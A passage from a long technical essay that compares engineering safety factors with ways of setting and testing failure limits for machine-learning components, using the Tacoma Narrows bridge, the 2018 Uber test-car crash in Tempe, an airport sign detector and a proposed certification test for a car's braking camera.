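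More transverse reinforcement at the edges of the wall increases the sway capacity predicted by a support vector machine but reduces the capacity predicted by the random forest. Annex D would still give two such models nearly equal factors if their scatter were equal. An engineer who wanted to strengthen a wall would reach opposite conclusions about adding this reinforcement, depending on the model, and dividing the predictions by a factor cannot show which conclusion is correct. Esteghamati and colleagues recommend starting from the variables that are important in mechanics. When they left out one of these, the shear stress on the wall, the remaining inputs could not make up for it.

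Engineers have plenty of this kind of knowledge about beams, and they can compare a doubtful prediction with a hand calculation, a full simulation or a test. They can also easily tell whether a beam falls outside the data, because it has only a few dimensions, all shown on the drawing. Degtyarev and colleagues published a web application that accepts only values within the ranges of the database, and they propose the model for preliminary design.

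The model's inputs omit some conditions, however. The database assumes that fasteners hold the floor deck to the beam about every 300 to 350 mm. The model would return the same strength for a beam whose deck was not yet fastened, although that beam could fail by twisting sideways, which happens in none of the 14,094 simulations.

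## Failure modes nobody had listed: the Tacoma Narrows bridge and the Tempe crash

Engineers who use the cellular-beam model know that an unfastened beam can twist sideways, and they can check for it separately. It is less clear that a safety factor protects against a failure that none of the designers' checks cover. The Tacoma Narrows suspension bridge in Washington State failed this way in 1940, as did an automated test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The bridge was strong enough for every load in its design calculations, and the car's radar detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the car hit her.

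### A bridge that passed its checks

The Tacoma Narrows bridge opened in July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November. Clark Eldridge's original design for the state had a truss 25 feet (7.6 metres) deep to stiffen the deck. The New York consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced the truss with solid steel girders 8 feet (2.4 metres) deep, according to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*. He expected his design to cut the cost from $11 million to $7 million. The centre span was 2,800 feet (853 metres) long, which was 350 times the depth of the girders and 72 times the width of the deck.

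Moisseiff did allow for wind, as a steady sideways push. In 1933 he and Frederick Lienhard published a theory of how a suspended deck bends under such a push. According to PDHonline, a provider of engineering courses, the theory held that the main cables would take up to half of the wind pressure. On that assumption, a narrow, shallow deck could be strong enough. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff investigated the collapse for the US government and submitted their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, in March 1941. Its first conclusion, quoted in Structure magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, was that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind, usually considered in the design of similar structures", which means that strength minus load effect was positive for every load on the list.

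The wind that morning blew at about 42 mph (68 km/h), and the deck was rising and falling in waves. Shortly after ten o'clock a band on the north cable slipped at mid-span and the deck began to twist. The twist was about 45 degrees at the quarter points of the span, according to Structure magazine. About an hour later the centre span fell into the water.

WSDOT's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine* attributes the twisting to torsional flutter, although experts still disagree about parts of the explanation. Wind separating from the solid girder formed swirls that lifted and twisted the deck. As the deck sprang back, its motion synchronized with the swirls, so the wind added energy to each twist. Soon the deck's motion controlled the swirls, and each twist caused a larger one.

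Stronger steel would not have helped much. Suppose each twist is 5% larger than the one before. The motion then doubles about every fourteen cycles, so a deck with twice the strength but the same stiffness, shape and damping lasts only about fourteen cycles longer. A deck that twists less easily, lets air through or absorbs energy can stop the growth. The engineers who built the replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, used all three remedies after wind-tunnel tests. ASCE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridges* lists a deeper and wider truss, slots in the deck and hydraulic dampers.

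Once engineers understood flutter, they could write a limit state for it as the wind speed at which twisting starts to grow minus the highest wind speed expected at the site. They could then apply a safety factor to it, as they do for any other limit state. In 1940, a safety factor on the strength of the steel did not protect against flutter, because that strength does not determine the wind speed at which twisting starts to grow.

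Engineers had once known about this danger. Four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, reviewed more than a century of suspension bridge failures and concluded that engineers had forgotten these difficulties. Wind had wrecked several early bridges with light, flexible decks, and John Roebling had designed the Brooklyn Bridge of 1883 to be stable against it. WSDOT adds that leading designers of the 1930s blamed the old failures on heavy traffic and poor workmanship. An analysis can therefore omit a failure mode that the profession once knew about.

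### What extra strength buys

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, writing with Neelke Doorn and separately with Niklas Möller, argues that a safety factor also protects against causes of failure outside the probability model. A roof with spare strength may survive the weight of water that collects above a blocked drain, even if nobody assigned that event a probability. On this view, an engineer who judges a safety factor only by the calculated β undervalues it.

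The opposing view is that a factor loses this protection once a committee tunes it tightly to a calculated target, because any strength beyond the target then looks like waste. For example, the factors that Köhler and colleagues found by computer brought designs closer to the target β, but the one for permanent loads was 12% lower than today's, so heavy concrete structures lost some of their reserve. The weight of concrete is predictable, but that doesn't make an unforeseen load or a hidden defect any less likely in a concrete floor.

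The bridge's history partly supports the opposing view. Moisseiff cut 17 feet of depth from Eldridge's design that his theory gave him no reason to keep, and leading engineers who studied that design told WSDOT that a bridge built to it would still be standing. But Moisseiff had no reliability target to tune to, since codes adopted those decades later. His case shows the danger of trimming a structure to fit an incomplete theory, whether or not the theory includes probabilities. It also qualifies the philosophers' argument, because the lost protection came from stiffness, which extra strength in a shallow girder would not have replaced.

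The disagreement therefore comes down to how many unlisted failures extra strength would prevent. Suppose first that it prevents none. Raising β from 3.8 to 4.3 reduces the fifty-year failure probability for the listed modes from 7.2 to 0.85 in 100,000. For rare failures the probabilities of listed and unlisted modes can simply be added, with these results:

| Unlisted failures per 100,000 | Total at β = 3.8 | Total at β = 4.3 | Reduction |
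|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 77% |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 37% |
| 100 | 107.2 | 100.9 | 6% |

In the middle row, where unlisted modes contribute 1 in 10,000, the stricter target prevents only about a third of all failures. Raising the target further, to β = 4.8, would lower the total only from 10.9 to 10.1, and would require another 6% of strength for a material like the one in the earlier example. If the extra strength at β = 4.3 also prevented half of the unlisted failures, the total would fall to 5.9. A review that found and removed the causes of half the unlisted failures would achieve the same.

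Nobody can calculate in advance how many failures will come from unlisted modes, because the calculation would need a list of those modes. For ordinary buildings, the accident record at least shows that the number is tolerable. A new kind of learned component has no such record, so its regulator doesn't know which row of the table applies. If the bottom row applies, most of the effort put into a stricter target for the listed modes is wasted.

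### A pedestrian without a predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test car struck and killed her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the impact from the car's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

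The software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, it assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It changed the woman's class repeatedly as she crossed towards the right-hand lane, where the car was driving.

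| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
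| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. That label alone would not have led it to predict that she would cross, because it did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict a crossing only if it kept the label long enough to work out the person's movement. None of this was a malfunction in the usual sense, and the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

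Discarding the earlier positions and omitting jaywalkers were design decisions that a reviewer could have found by reading the design. But if the classifier was learned, as is usual in such systems, the reviewer could not have found in any document that it would label a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Both the unstable labels and the rules that made them dangerous were necessary for the crash.

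Uber knew about jaywalkers. It trained the operators who supervised its cars to watch for them, and these operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers routinely. Its cars had already driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet Uber had no corporate safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. As with the bridge, the analysis omitted a hazard that people had already experienced.

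By the time the software detected the danger, it could not avoid the woman without braking harder than its limit of 7 metres per second squared. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, it sounded an alarm and began only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The operator was supposed to take over, but she had been looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before impact.

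The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and traces several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. It estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, partly because Uber's radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other.

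Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system switched on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. Uber had removed these safeguards for practical reasons, much as Moisseiff had removed the deep truss. Each would have worked even if nobody had identified the faulty path prediction.

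### Safety reserves in machine learning

Two years before the Tempe crash, researchers had tried to give learned components something like a safety factor. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) follow Möller and colleagues in defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. Ordinary training reduces only the average error on the available data. It gives no protection if those data differ from what the component meets in use, or if they contain no examples from a large part of the possible inputs.

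Their proposal represents what the developer does not know by a parameter θ, such as the proportion of pedestrians that a car will meet at night. For a model h, R(h, θ) is the expected loss when θ has a particular value, and R*(θ) is the loss of the best model for that value. The developer then chooses the model for which the worst ratio

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

is smallest, or limits this ratio to a stated value. This is the counterpart of a safety factor. Replacing the ratio by the difference R(h, θ) − R*(θ) gives the counterpart of a safety margin.

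A developer is choosing between two hypothetical pedestrian detectors. Detector A misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night, while detector B misses 2% by day and 3% at night. The developer knows only that between 10% and 60% of pedestrians will appear at night.

| Share of pedestrians at night | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| 60% | 4.0% | 2.6% |

A developer with test data from the first row would choose A. But B is the robust choice, because its worst ratio is 2.1/1.5, or 1.40, while A's is 4.0/2.6, or 1.54. B also has the smaller worst difference, at 0.6 percentage points compared with 1.4 for A.

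This is a sensible way to choose a model, but it lacks two properties of a structural safety factor. A beam's safety factor compares its strength with the load it must carry, whereas this ratio compares one model with the best available alternative. Detector B could have a perfect ratio of 1 and still miss far too many people. The method also protects only against the uncertainties that the developer has put into θ. If the developer includes night-time but not people pushing bicycles, there is no reserve for failures to detect people pushing bicycles.

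Varshney and Alemzadeh consider it nearly impossible to list every possible outcome for learned components in physical systems such as cars, because there are so many. Yet *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, describes the heart of safety engineering as the effort to "exhaustively identify all potential harms" and estimate the severity and probability of each. Engineers then design the system to keep its total risk below a tolerable level, often by giving each component a share of the permitted risk. If the list of harms is incomplete, the shares can add up to the permitted total while the real risk is much higher.

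The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 addresses part of this gap for road vehicles. The National Academies describe it as a complement to older standards that deal with faults. It covers the risks that arise when a system works as intended but meets a situation beyond its capabilities, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The Tempe crash fits the first description well. However, an engineer following such a standard still has to identify the situation before dealing with it. Uber's training course for operators covered jaywalking, but its path-prediction software did not account for it.

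### Distance and time as margins

Engineers can divide a material's strength by a safety factor, but a class label is not a quantity they can divide. A classifier usually calculates a score for each class, and a developer can make it more cautious by changing the threshold, for instance by treating an object as a pedestrian at a score of 0.2 instead of 0.5. The classifier then detects more pedestrians but also raises more false alarms. However, Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that distance from the boundary between two classes is a poor measure of confidence where training examples are scarce. An unfamiliar object can get a high score for the wrong class, so a safety factor applied to the score would be least reliable in unfamiliar situations, where it is most needed.

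The vehicle as a whole does have a measurable margin. If the car recognises a hazard at distance d, travels at speed v, needs a time t to react and then brakes at a rate a, the margin is

g = d − (v · t + v² / 2a)

The available distance takes the place of strength, and the stopping distance that of the load effect. Both are in metres, so an engineer can apply a factor to either. In the simulations, Volvo's system detected the woman at 50 metres. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) needs about 47 metres to stop, so the ratio of available to required distance is only 1.06. At 25 mph (40 km/h) it needs about 20 metres, and the ratio is 2.5. A regulator who required a factor of 1.5 would in effect set a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h).

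Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which added about 13 metres to the stopping distance at 44 mph. With that limit, the car could not have stopped within 50 metres. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as quickly and ended the one-second suppression. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph, and it reported no increase in false alarms at that speed.

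Doorn and Hansson say that a margin of strength can protect against causes of failure that nobody has listed. A margin of distance can do the same, provided that the causes only delay the response. Glare, a dirty lens and a changing label all use up the same few seconds. In Tempe, the radar detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away. At 44 mph, this left about three seconds to recognise the danger, in addition to the one-second reaction time. The software took 4.4 seconds to recognise it. At 25 mph, the same distance would have left nearly eight seconds.

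A system can also use an object's distance and speed to predict its path without having to classify the object correctly. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to consider that a pedestrian might cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact. The NTSB reports this result, but Uber produced it with its own software and already knew the details of the crash.

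Extra distance does not help if the software never predicts a collision. The car then reaches the pedestrian without braking, and a lower speed only makes the impact less severe. Calibrating a factor on stopping distance therefore requires measuring how long recognition takes and how often it fails completely. The rate of complete failure is a failure rate of the learned component itself.

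## An airport sign detector and the failure target of an aircraft

Aviation regulators set a maximum acceptable failure rate for each severity of harm, and engineers divide that rate among the parts of an aircraft. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, extends this division to a neural network that detects no-entry signs beside a taxiway. The result is a limit on how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. Developers can design and test to this limit, much as an engineer designs a beam with a partial factor.

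### Failure rates for hardware, rigour for software

A quantitative safety objective is the highest acceptable average probability of a failure with a given severity, usually per flight hour. A minor failure slightly reduces safety margins, slightly increases the crew's workload, or causes passengers physical discomfort, and its objective is 1 in 1,000. The table gives the usual objectives for large airliners and the development assurance level normally assigned to each severity.

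| Severity of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A |

Each step in severity makes the objective a hundred times stricter, whereas the target failure probabilities for all three consequence classes of the first Eurocodes span a factor of only about 130.

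Engineers divide an objective with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the component failures that could cause it and combines their probabilities. By convention, they assign a share only to hardware, such as pumps and circuit boards, which wears out or breaks at rates they can measure. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, so the aviation guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead prescribe a development assurance level, which determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the program. Assigning level A to software therefore doesn't imply that it fails once in a billion hours. Structural engineers' checks against gross errors are similar in that they have no probability attached.

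A learned component is hard to fit into this division because much of the prescribed rigour consists of tracing code back to requirements. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *Final Report AFE 87*, summarise the work of a group that included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration. They point out that existing assurance requires explicitly specified behaviour that reviewers can trace to the source code, which machine learning does not provide. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard to fill this gap. Their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), adds that humans cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Ordinary software can also enter service with known errors, which its developers record and assess one by one. The developers of a learned component cannot list every input it gets wrong,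 so they must accept a rate of error instead. For example, a sign detector that misses the sign in one image out of ten may still be good enough.

Yet a trained network whose parameters no longer change is as deterministic as any other program. If it overlooks a sign in a particular image, it will overlook it every time it receives that image. Pai therefore takes the randomness from the inputs and defines the probability of failure as

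P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, 1(x) is 1 if the network's answer to x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and Pr(x) is how often x occurs in use. The probability therefore depends on the operational profile as well as on the network. Suppose that a detector overlooks signs in 20% of images taken in low sun and in 5% of all others. At an airport where a tenth of the images have low sun, it misses 6.5%. At an airport where the share is 40%, the same detector misses 11%.

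### From a flight hour to a single sign

The sign detector is part of an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground, which Pai adapts from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues. No-entry signs mark places that a taxiing aircraft must not enter, such as a taxiway reserved for traffic in the other direction. A neural network checks each image from a forward-facing camera for a sign. If a simple rule applied to the network's outputs for twelve images confirms a sign, the system warns the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but the analysis covers only the warning.

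Pilots look out for these signs anyway, so the warning is extra protection in case the crew is distracted. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore classed a missing or false warning as a minor failure, with an objective of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. In their fault tree, they allotted 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Over an average flight of four hours, this is 1 in 10,000 per hour, or a tenth of the objective. They left the rest for other causes. An aircraft meets two no-entry signs per flight on average, so they halved the figure to 2 in 10,000. Pai states this target per taxi operation, although halving it in effect makes it a limit for each sign.

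Pai keeps these numbers but changes the tree. Under the recommended practice, only hardware failures count as basic events, so Pai leaves out errors in the ordinary software of the brake controller and the warning system. However, the revised tree includes the probability of insufficient performance by the learned component alongside random hardware failures. It also classifies a missed sign as a malfunction, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues had equated it with loss of the warning function. All the equipment may be running normally when the network misses a sign. The car in Tempe likewise reported no failures while its software misjudged the pedestrian's path.

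### Six detections in twelve images

The time available determines the number of images. An aircraft taxiing at its maximum speed of 30 knots covers 15.4 metres per second. If the pilot takes three seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 66 metres to stop. The system must detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for collecting the twelve images.

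Pai sets the rule that the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. Seven misses are therefore enough to lose the sign. If the network misses it in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the number of misses has a binomial distribution, and

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12

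where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 · 0.1^7 · 0.9^5, or about 4.7 in 100,000. The other five terms bring the total to 5.0 in 100,000.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5 in 10 million |
| 10% | 5 in 100,000 |
| 12.4% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 20% | 3.9 in 1,000 |

A miss rate of 12.4% just meets the target. Pai rounds this down to a maximum of 10%, which means a detection rate of at least 90%. Halving the miss rate from 10% to 5% makes a missed sign a hundred times rarer, much as adding a little steel to a beam greatly reduces its chance of failure.

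The tolerable miss rate falls to about 9% if the system needs seven detections and rises to about 18% if five are enough. Requiring fewer detections makes false warnings more likely, but Pai doesn't calculate how likely. The analysis covers only scenes that contain a no-entry sign, and it assumes that nothing else in them resembles one, that the camera works, and that the images reach the network undamaged. Pai concedes that the present requirements are too optimistic, because false warnings would use up part of the same allowance.

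The result also depends on the choice of distribution. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, which is less exact than the binomial for a fixed number of images, and allowed a miss rate of 19% with a rule of five detections. The binomial formula gives 4 missed signs in 10,000 for these values, twice the target.

### A margin for the test

A developer can never know the true miss rate, only the rate in a test. To decide how large the test must be, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to stray from the true average. The number of samples n must satisfy

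n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and the true miss rate, and δ is the accepted probability that the difference exceeds ε. Pai sets δ at 1 in 1,000.

ε must not exceed 0.024, the gap between the required rate of 0.1 and the tolerable rate of 0.124. Pai multiplies this gap by a margin of safety of 0.5, which gives ε = 0.012. Since ln(2,000) is 7.6, the formula yields 7.6/(2 · 0.012²), or 26,393 independent samples. Without the margin, about 6,600 would be enough. Hoeffding's inequality requires more samples than most methods because it makes no assumption about the distribution of the errors. Pai mentions a normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 6,800 samples for the same tolerance of 0.012.

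The margin does provide some safety. Suppose the network misses exactly 10% of the signs in the test images. With the margin, its true miss rate should be no higher than 11.2%. At that rate, the binomial formula gives about 1 missed sign in 10,000, which is half the target. Without the margin, the true rate could be 12.4%, which would only just meet the target.

A partial factor increases when the target is stricter or the material more variable, but Pai selects a margin of 0.5, and nothing in the method would change it for a more serious failure. A partial factor also allows for the variation of real beams, while the margin allows only for chance in drawing the test images. It gives no protection if those images come from the wrong airports or seasons. An engineer who applies a partial factor builds a stronger beam, but a developer who applies this margin collects four times as many test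 images without changing the detector.

The closer counterpart of a partial factor is the ratio of the tolerable miss rate to the required one, 0.124/0.1, or 1.24. To meet the stricter rate, the developer must build a better detector, which cuts missed signs from 2 in 10,000 to 5 in 100,000. But the required 0.1 is a convenient round value. Code committees calibrate their factors over hundreds of typical designs, and nobody has done this for sign detectors. The reduction in missed signs also holds only if the images are independent.

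### Images that fail together

Twelve images taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light, through the same lens. If the sun shines into the camera in the first image, it probably does so in the twelfth. Suppose glare hides 1 sign in 1,000 in all twelve of its images. The system misses all those signs, so the probability of missing a sign is at least 1 in 1,000, five times the target. Such glare adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the average miss rate, so a tester looking at that average would hardly notice it.

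A milder dependence can be even more harmful. In the last row of the table below, the network misses the sign in 30% of images taken in heavy rain. All three invented detectors miss the sign in 10% of images on average.

| Pattern of misses | Probability of missing a sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every image, independently | 5 in 100,000 | A quarter |
| One sign in 1,000 hidden in every image, about 9.9% missed otherwise | 1.05 in 1,000 | 5 times |
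| 30% for one sign in ten, in rain, and 7.8% otherwise | 3.9 in 1,000 | 19 times |

The second detector would still miss 1 sign in 1,000 even if its miss rate outside glare fell from 9.9% to 5%. To fix this, the developer has to reduce the glare or add a source of information that works in spite of it, such as a map of the airport's signs combined with satellite positioning. That source helps only to the extent that it does not fail in the same conditions as the detector.

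The test also requires its 26,393 samples to be independent. If a tester takes twelve images from each approach to a sign, the samples come from only about 2,200 approaches. In the worst case, the network gets either every image from an approach right or every one wrong, so the test has only about 2,200 independent results. The tolerance ε is then 0.042 instead of 0.012, and a network that misses 10% of the test images could have a true miss rate of 14.2%, above the tolerable 12.4%.

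Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated time series and that the independence condition "is not met", but argues that the binomial formula serves only to set requirements. When developers later verify the component, they must use real, correlated image sequences rather than rely on the formula. One of the ten requirements is the original target, that the probability of missing a sign must stay below 2 in 10,000. A component that is shown to meet this requirement is acceptable regardless of how its misses cluster.

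This part of the defence is sound, but it gives the limit of 10% per image a smaller role than the derivation suggests. Meeting the limit is a reasonable first goal for a developer, but it does not show that the component meets the target. To show that, a tester has to count missed signs instead of missed images. About 15,000 approaches without a missed sign would demonstrate the target with 95% confidence, if the approaches are independent and represent real use. A detector with the glare problem would miss about 15 signs in such a test.

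Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Requirements derived from random behaviour would then be the minimum any component has to meet. But networks with the same miss rate can fall at very different points in this range. One that misses 10% of images at random stays within the target, while one that misses every image of one sign in ten, and none of the others, exceeds it by a factor of 500.

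Another requirement comes closer to addressing the problem. It limits the share of missed images in a set of twelve to 18.7%, which is the average number of misses plus one standard deviation, divided by twelve. Three misses exceed this limit. But even if the images were fully independent, a network with a 10% miss rate would miss three or more images at about one sign in nine, so the limit cannot hold for every set.

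The formula also requires a constant miss rate. Pai warns that the rate may drift over the years as the inputs change, and proposes describing the operational domain carefully and considering how long the inputs will stay stable. The description should also include unusual and extreme inputs and their frequencies. If nobody thinks of glare and estimates how often it hides a sign, for example, the test data may contain too little glare, and the measured miss rate will then be lower than the rate in service.

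### What a catastrophic failure would demand

The target of 2 in 10,000 is comparatively easy to meet because pilots are still looking for the signs too. If missing a sign were catastrophic, the objective would be 1 in a billion per flight hour. Dividing that in the same proportions would give a target of 2 in 10 billion per sign, which is a million times stricter.

If the system needs six detections in twelve images and misses are independent, the network would meet this target with a miss rate of about 1.6% per image instead of 12.4%. A developer might well achieve that rate, and a test with tens of thousands of independent images could support the claim. The system would also have to miss fewer than one sign in 5 billion because of glare, dirt or anything else that affects all twelve images. No practical test could show this, and the glare in the earlier example would cause 5 million times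 as many misses as the target allows.

A stricter objective therefore makes the result depend more on the assumption of independence and less on the quality of the network. Pai notes that the braking system has a single chain from camera to warning, so losing any element disables it, and calls this the weakest arrangement for safety. Engineers would normally add a separate channel where a failure would be catastrophic. They would then have to show that the two channels do not fail together, which is the same problem of independence as with the twelve images.

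### Rules still in draft

The rules that would govern such a component are unfinished. The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has existed since 2019, and its draft standard is ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the standard as the first international one on developing and certifying AI built into aircraft and ground equipment. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft in August 2025, they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due by mid-2027.

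The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. The proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to individual fields of aviation.

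EASA also publishes concept papers, which give guidance ahead of binding rules. The 2024 edition deals with AI that assists people or works alongside them, so it would cover the warning to a taxiing crew. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a third edition for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, which may have no human user. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) insisted that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. In the same paper, EASA accepted that requirements may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour, and asked for evidence that the system works safely within its stated operational domain, with a clear link to the safety assessment.

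According to Pai, EASA's 2024 concept paper proposes to relate quantitative safety objectives to the performance of learned components but does not explain how to derive valid performance requirements from those objectives. Pai tries to show how to make this link in numbers and expects regulators to make such a link mandatory. Parts of the sign-detector study have contributed to the joint committee's work.

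As of August 2025, the SAE International and EUROCAE committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and it counts random failures only in the hardware that runs the model. This keeps the old division intact. But the committee also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds and with accepting some errors, so "correct" comes to mean something like "wrong no more often than allowed". An applicant then has to find the allowed error rate with a calculation like the one for the sign detector.

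The draft standard limits the damage that a mistake in this calculation could do. It covers only components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards, and it excludes any component that needs a development assurance level above C. A sign detector that only warns the crew falls within these limits, but a component whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic normally does not. SAE International and EUROCAE describe the limit on assurance levels as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. Writers of building codes usually respond to greater uncertainty by requiring a larger safety factor, which still lets the engineer build. The developer of a level A component, however, could not use the draft standard, no matter how low the component's miss rate was in tests.

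## A car's braking camera and a certificate for one failure in a billion hours

Missing a no-entry sign counted as a minor failure because the pilots were looking for the sign as well. An automatic emergency brake acts when the driver has failed to react, so a missed pedestrian can be fatal. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes holding the brake's camera to aviation's strictest limit, one failure in a billion hours, and checking it with a statistical test. The tester feeds images to the neural network and reads its outputs, without needing to know the network's internal structure.

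### A public limit and a repeatable test

The procedure has two stages. In Stage One, a public authority sets the tolerable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies, such as how much glare or sensor noise the camera must cope with. Levy and Perl compare this decision to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. In Stage Two, a tester calculates an upper bound on the network's failure probability under those conditions. The network passes only if this bound is no higher than the tolerable probability. Anyone can repeat the test with the published settings, so a second tester can expose a false certificate. A major software update or a change in the conditions requires a new test. If the car leaves the certified conditions while driving, a runtime monitor should switch it to a safe manoeuvre.

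Building codes separate the two steps in the same way, but their targets are based largely on past practice. Levy and Perl take their figure from aviation and leave its justification to public debate, because many new uses of AI have no accident record.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that at a rate of one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a single such failure in thirty years. But at the same rate, 100 million cars each driven 300 hours a year would have 30 failures every year.

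Levy and Perl designed the procedure because laws on AI require safety without stating how much. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks (Article 9) and to make the systems accurate and robust (Article 15), but it sets no numerical limit on failures and no method for measuring them. The voluntary risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI don't set these either. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). These articles largely don't apply to cars, which Article 2 leaves to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so a certificate for a braking camera would need a place in those rules instead.

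### Wrong-class scores and the normal curve

The test in Stage Two combines two existing methods. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate how often small random changes to one image make a network misclassify it. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend the estimate to a whole class of images, such as all those that show a pedestrian. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an image that the network classifies correctly, and make hundreds or thousands of randomly altered copies. No pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount.
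2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong class.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they do not, apply a power transformation (the Box-Cox transformation) and check again. If they still do not, the method gives no result for this image.
4. Calculate how many standard deviations lie between the average score and a chosen threshold, and read the probability of exceeding the threshold from the normal curve.
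5. Repeat this for many images of the class, average the probabilities, and add an allowance for the chance selection of images.

Levy and Katz show the calculation for an image from CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs. Across 10,000 altered copies of the image, the highest wrong-class score averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. They set the threshold at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, about 4% of copies would score above it. For another image, the scores followed a normal distribution only after the transformation. The threshold was then 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of exceeding it was between 1 and 2 in 10,000.

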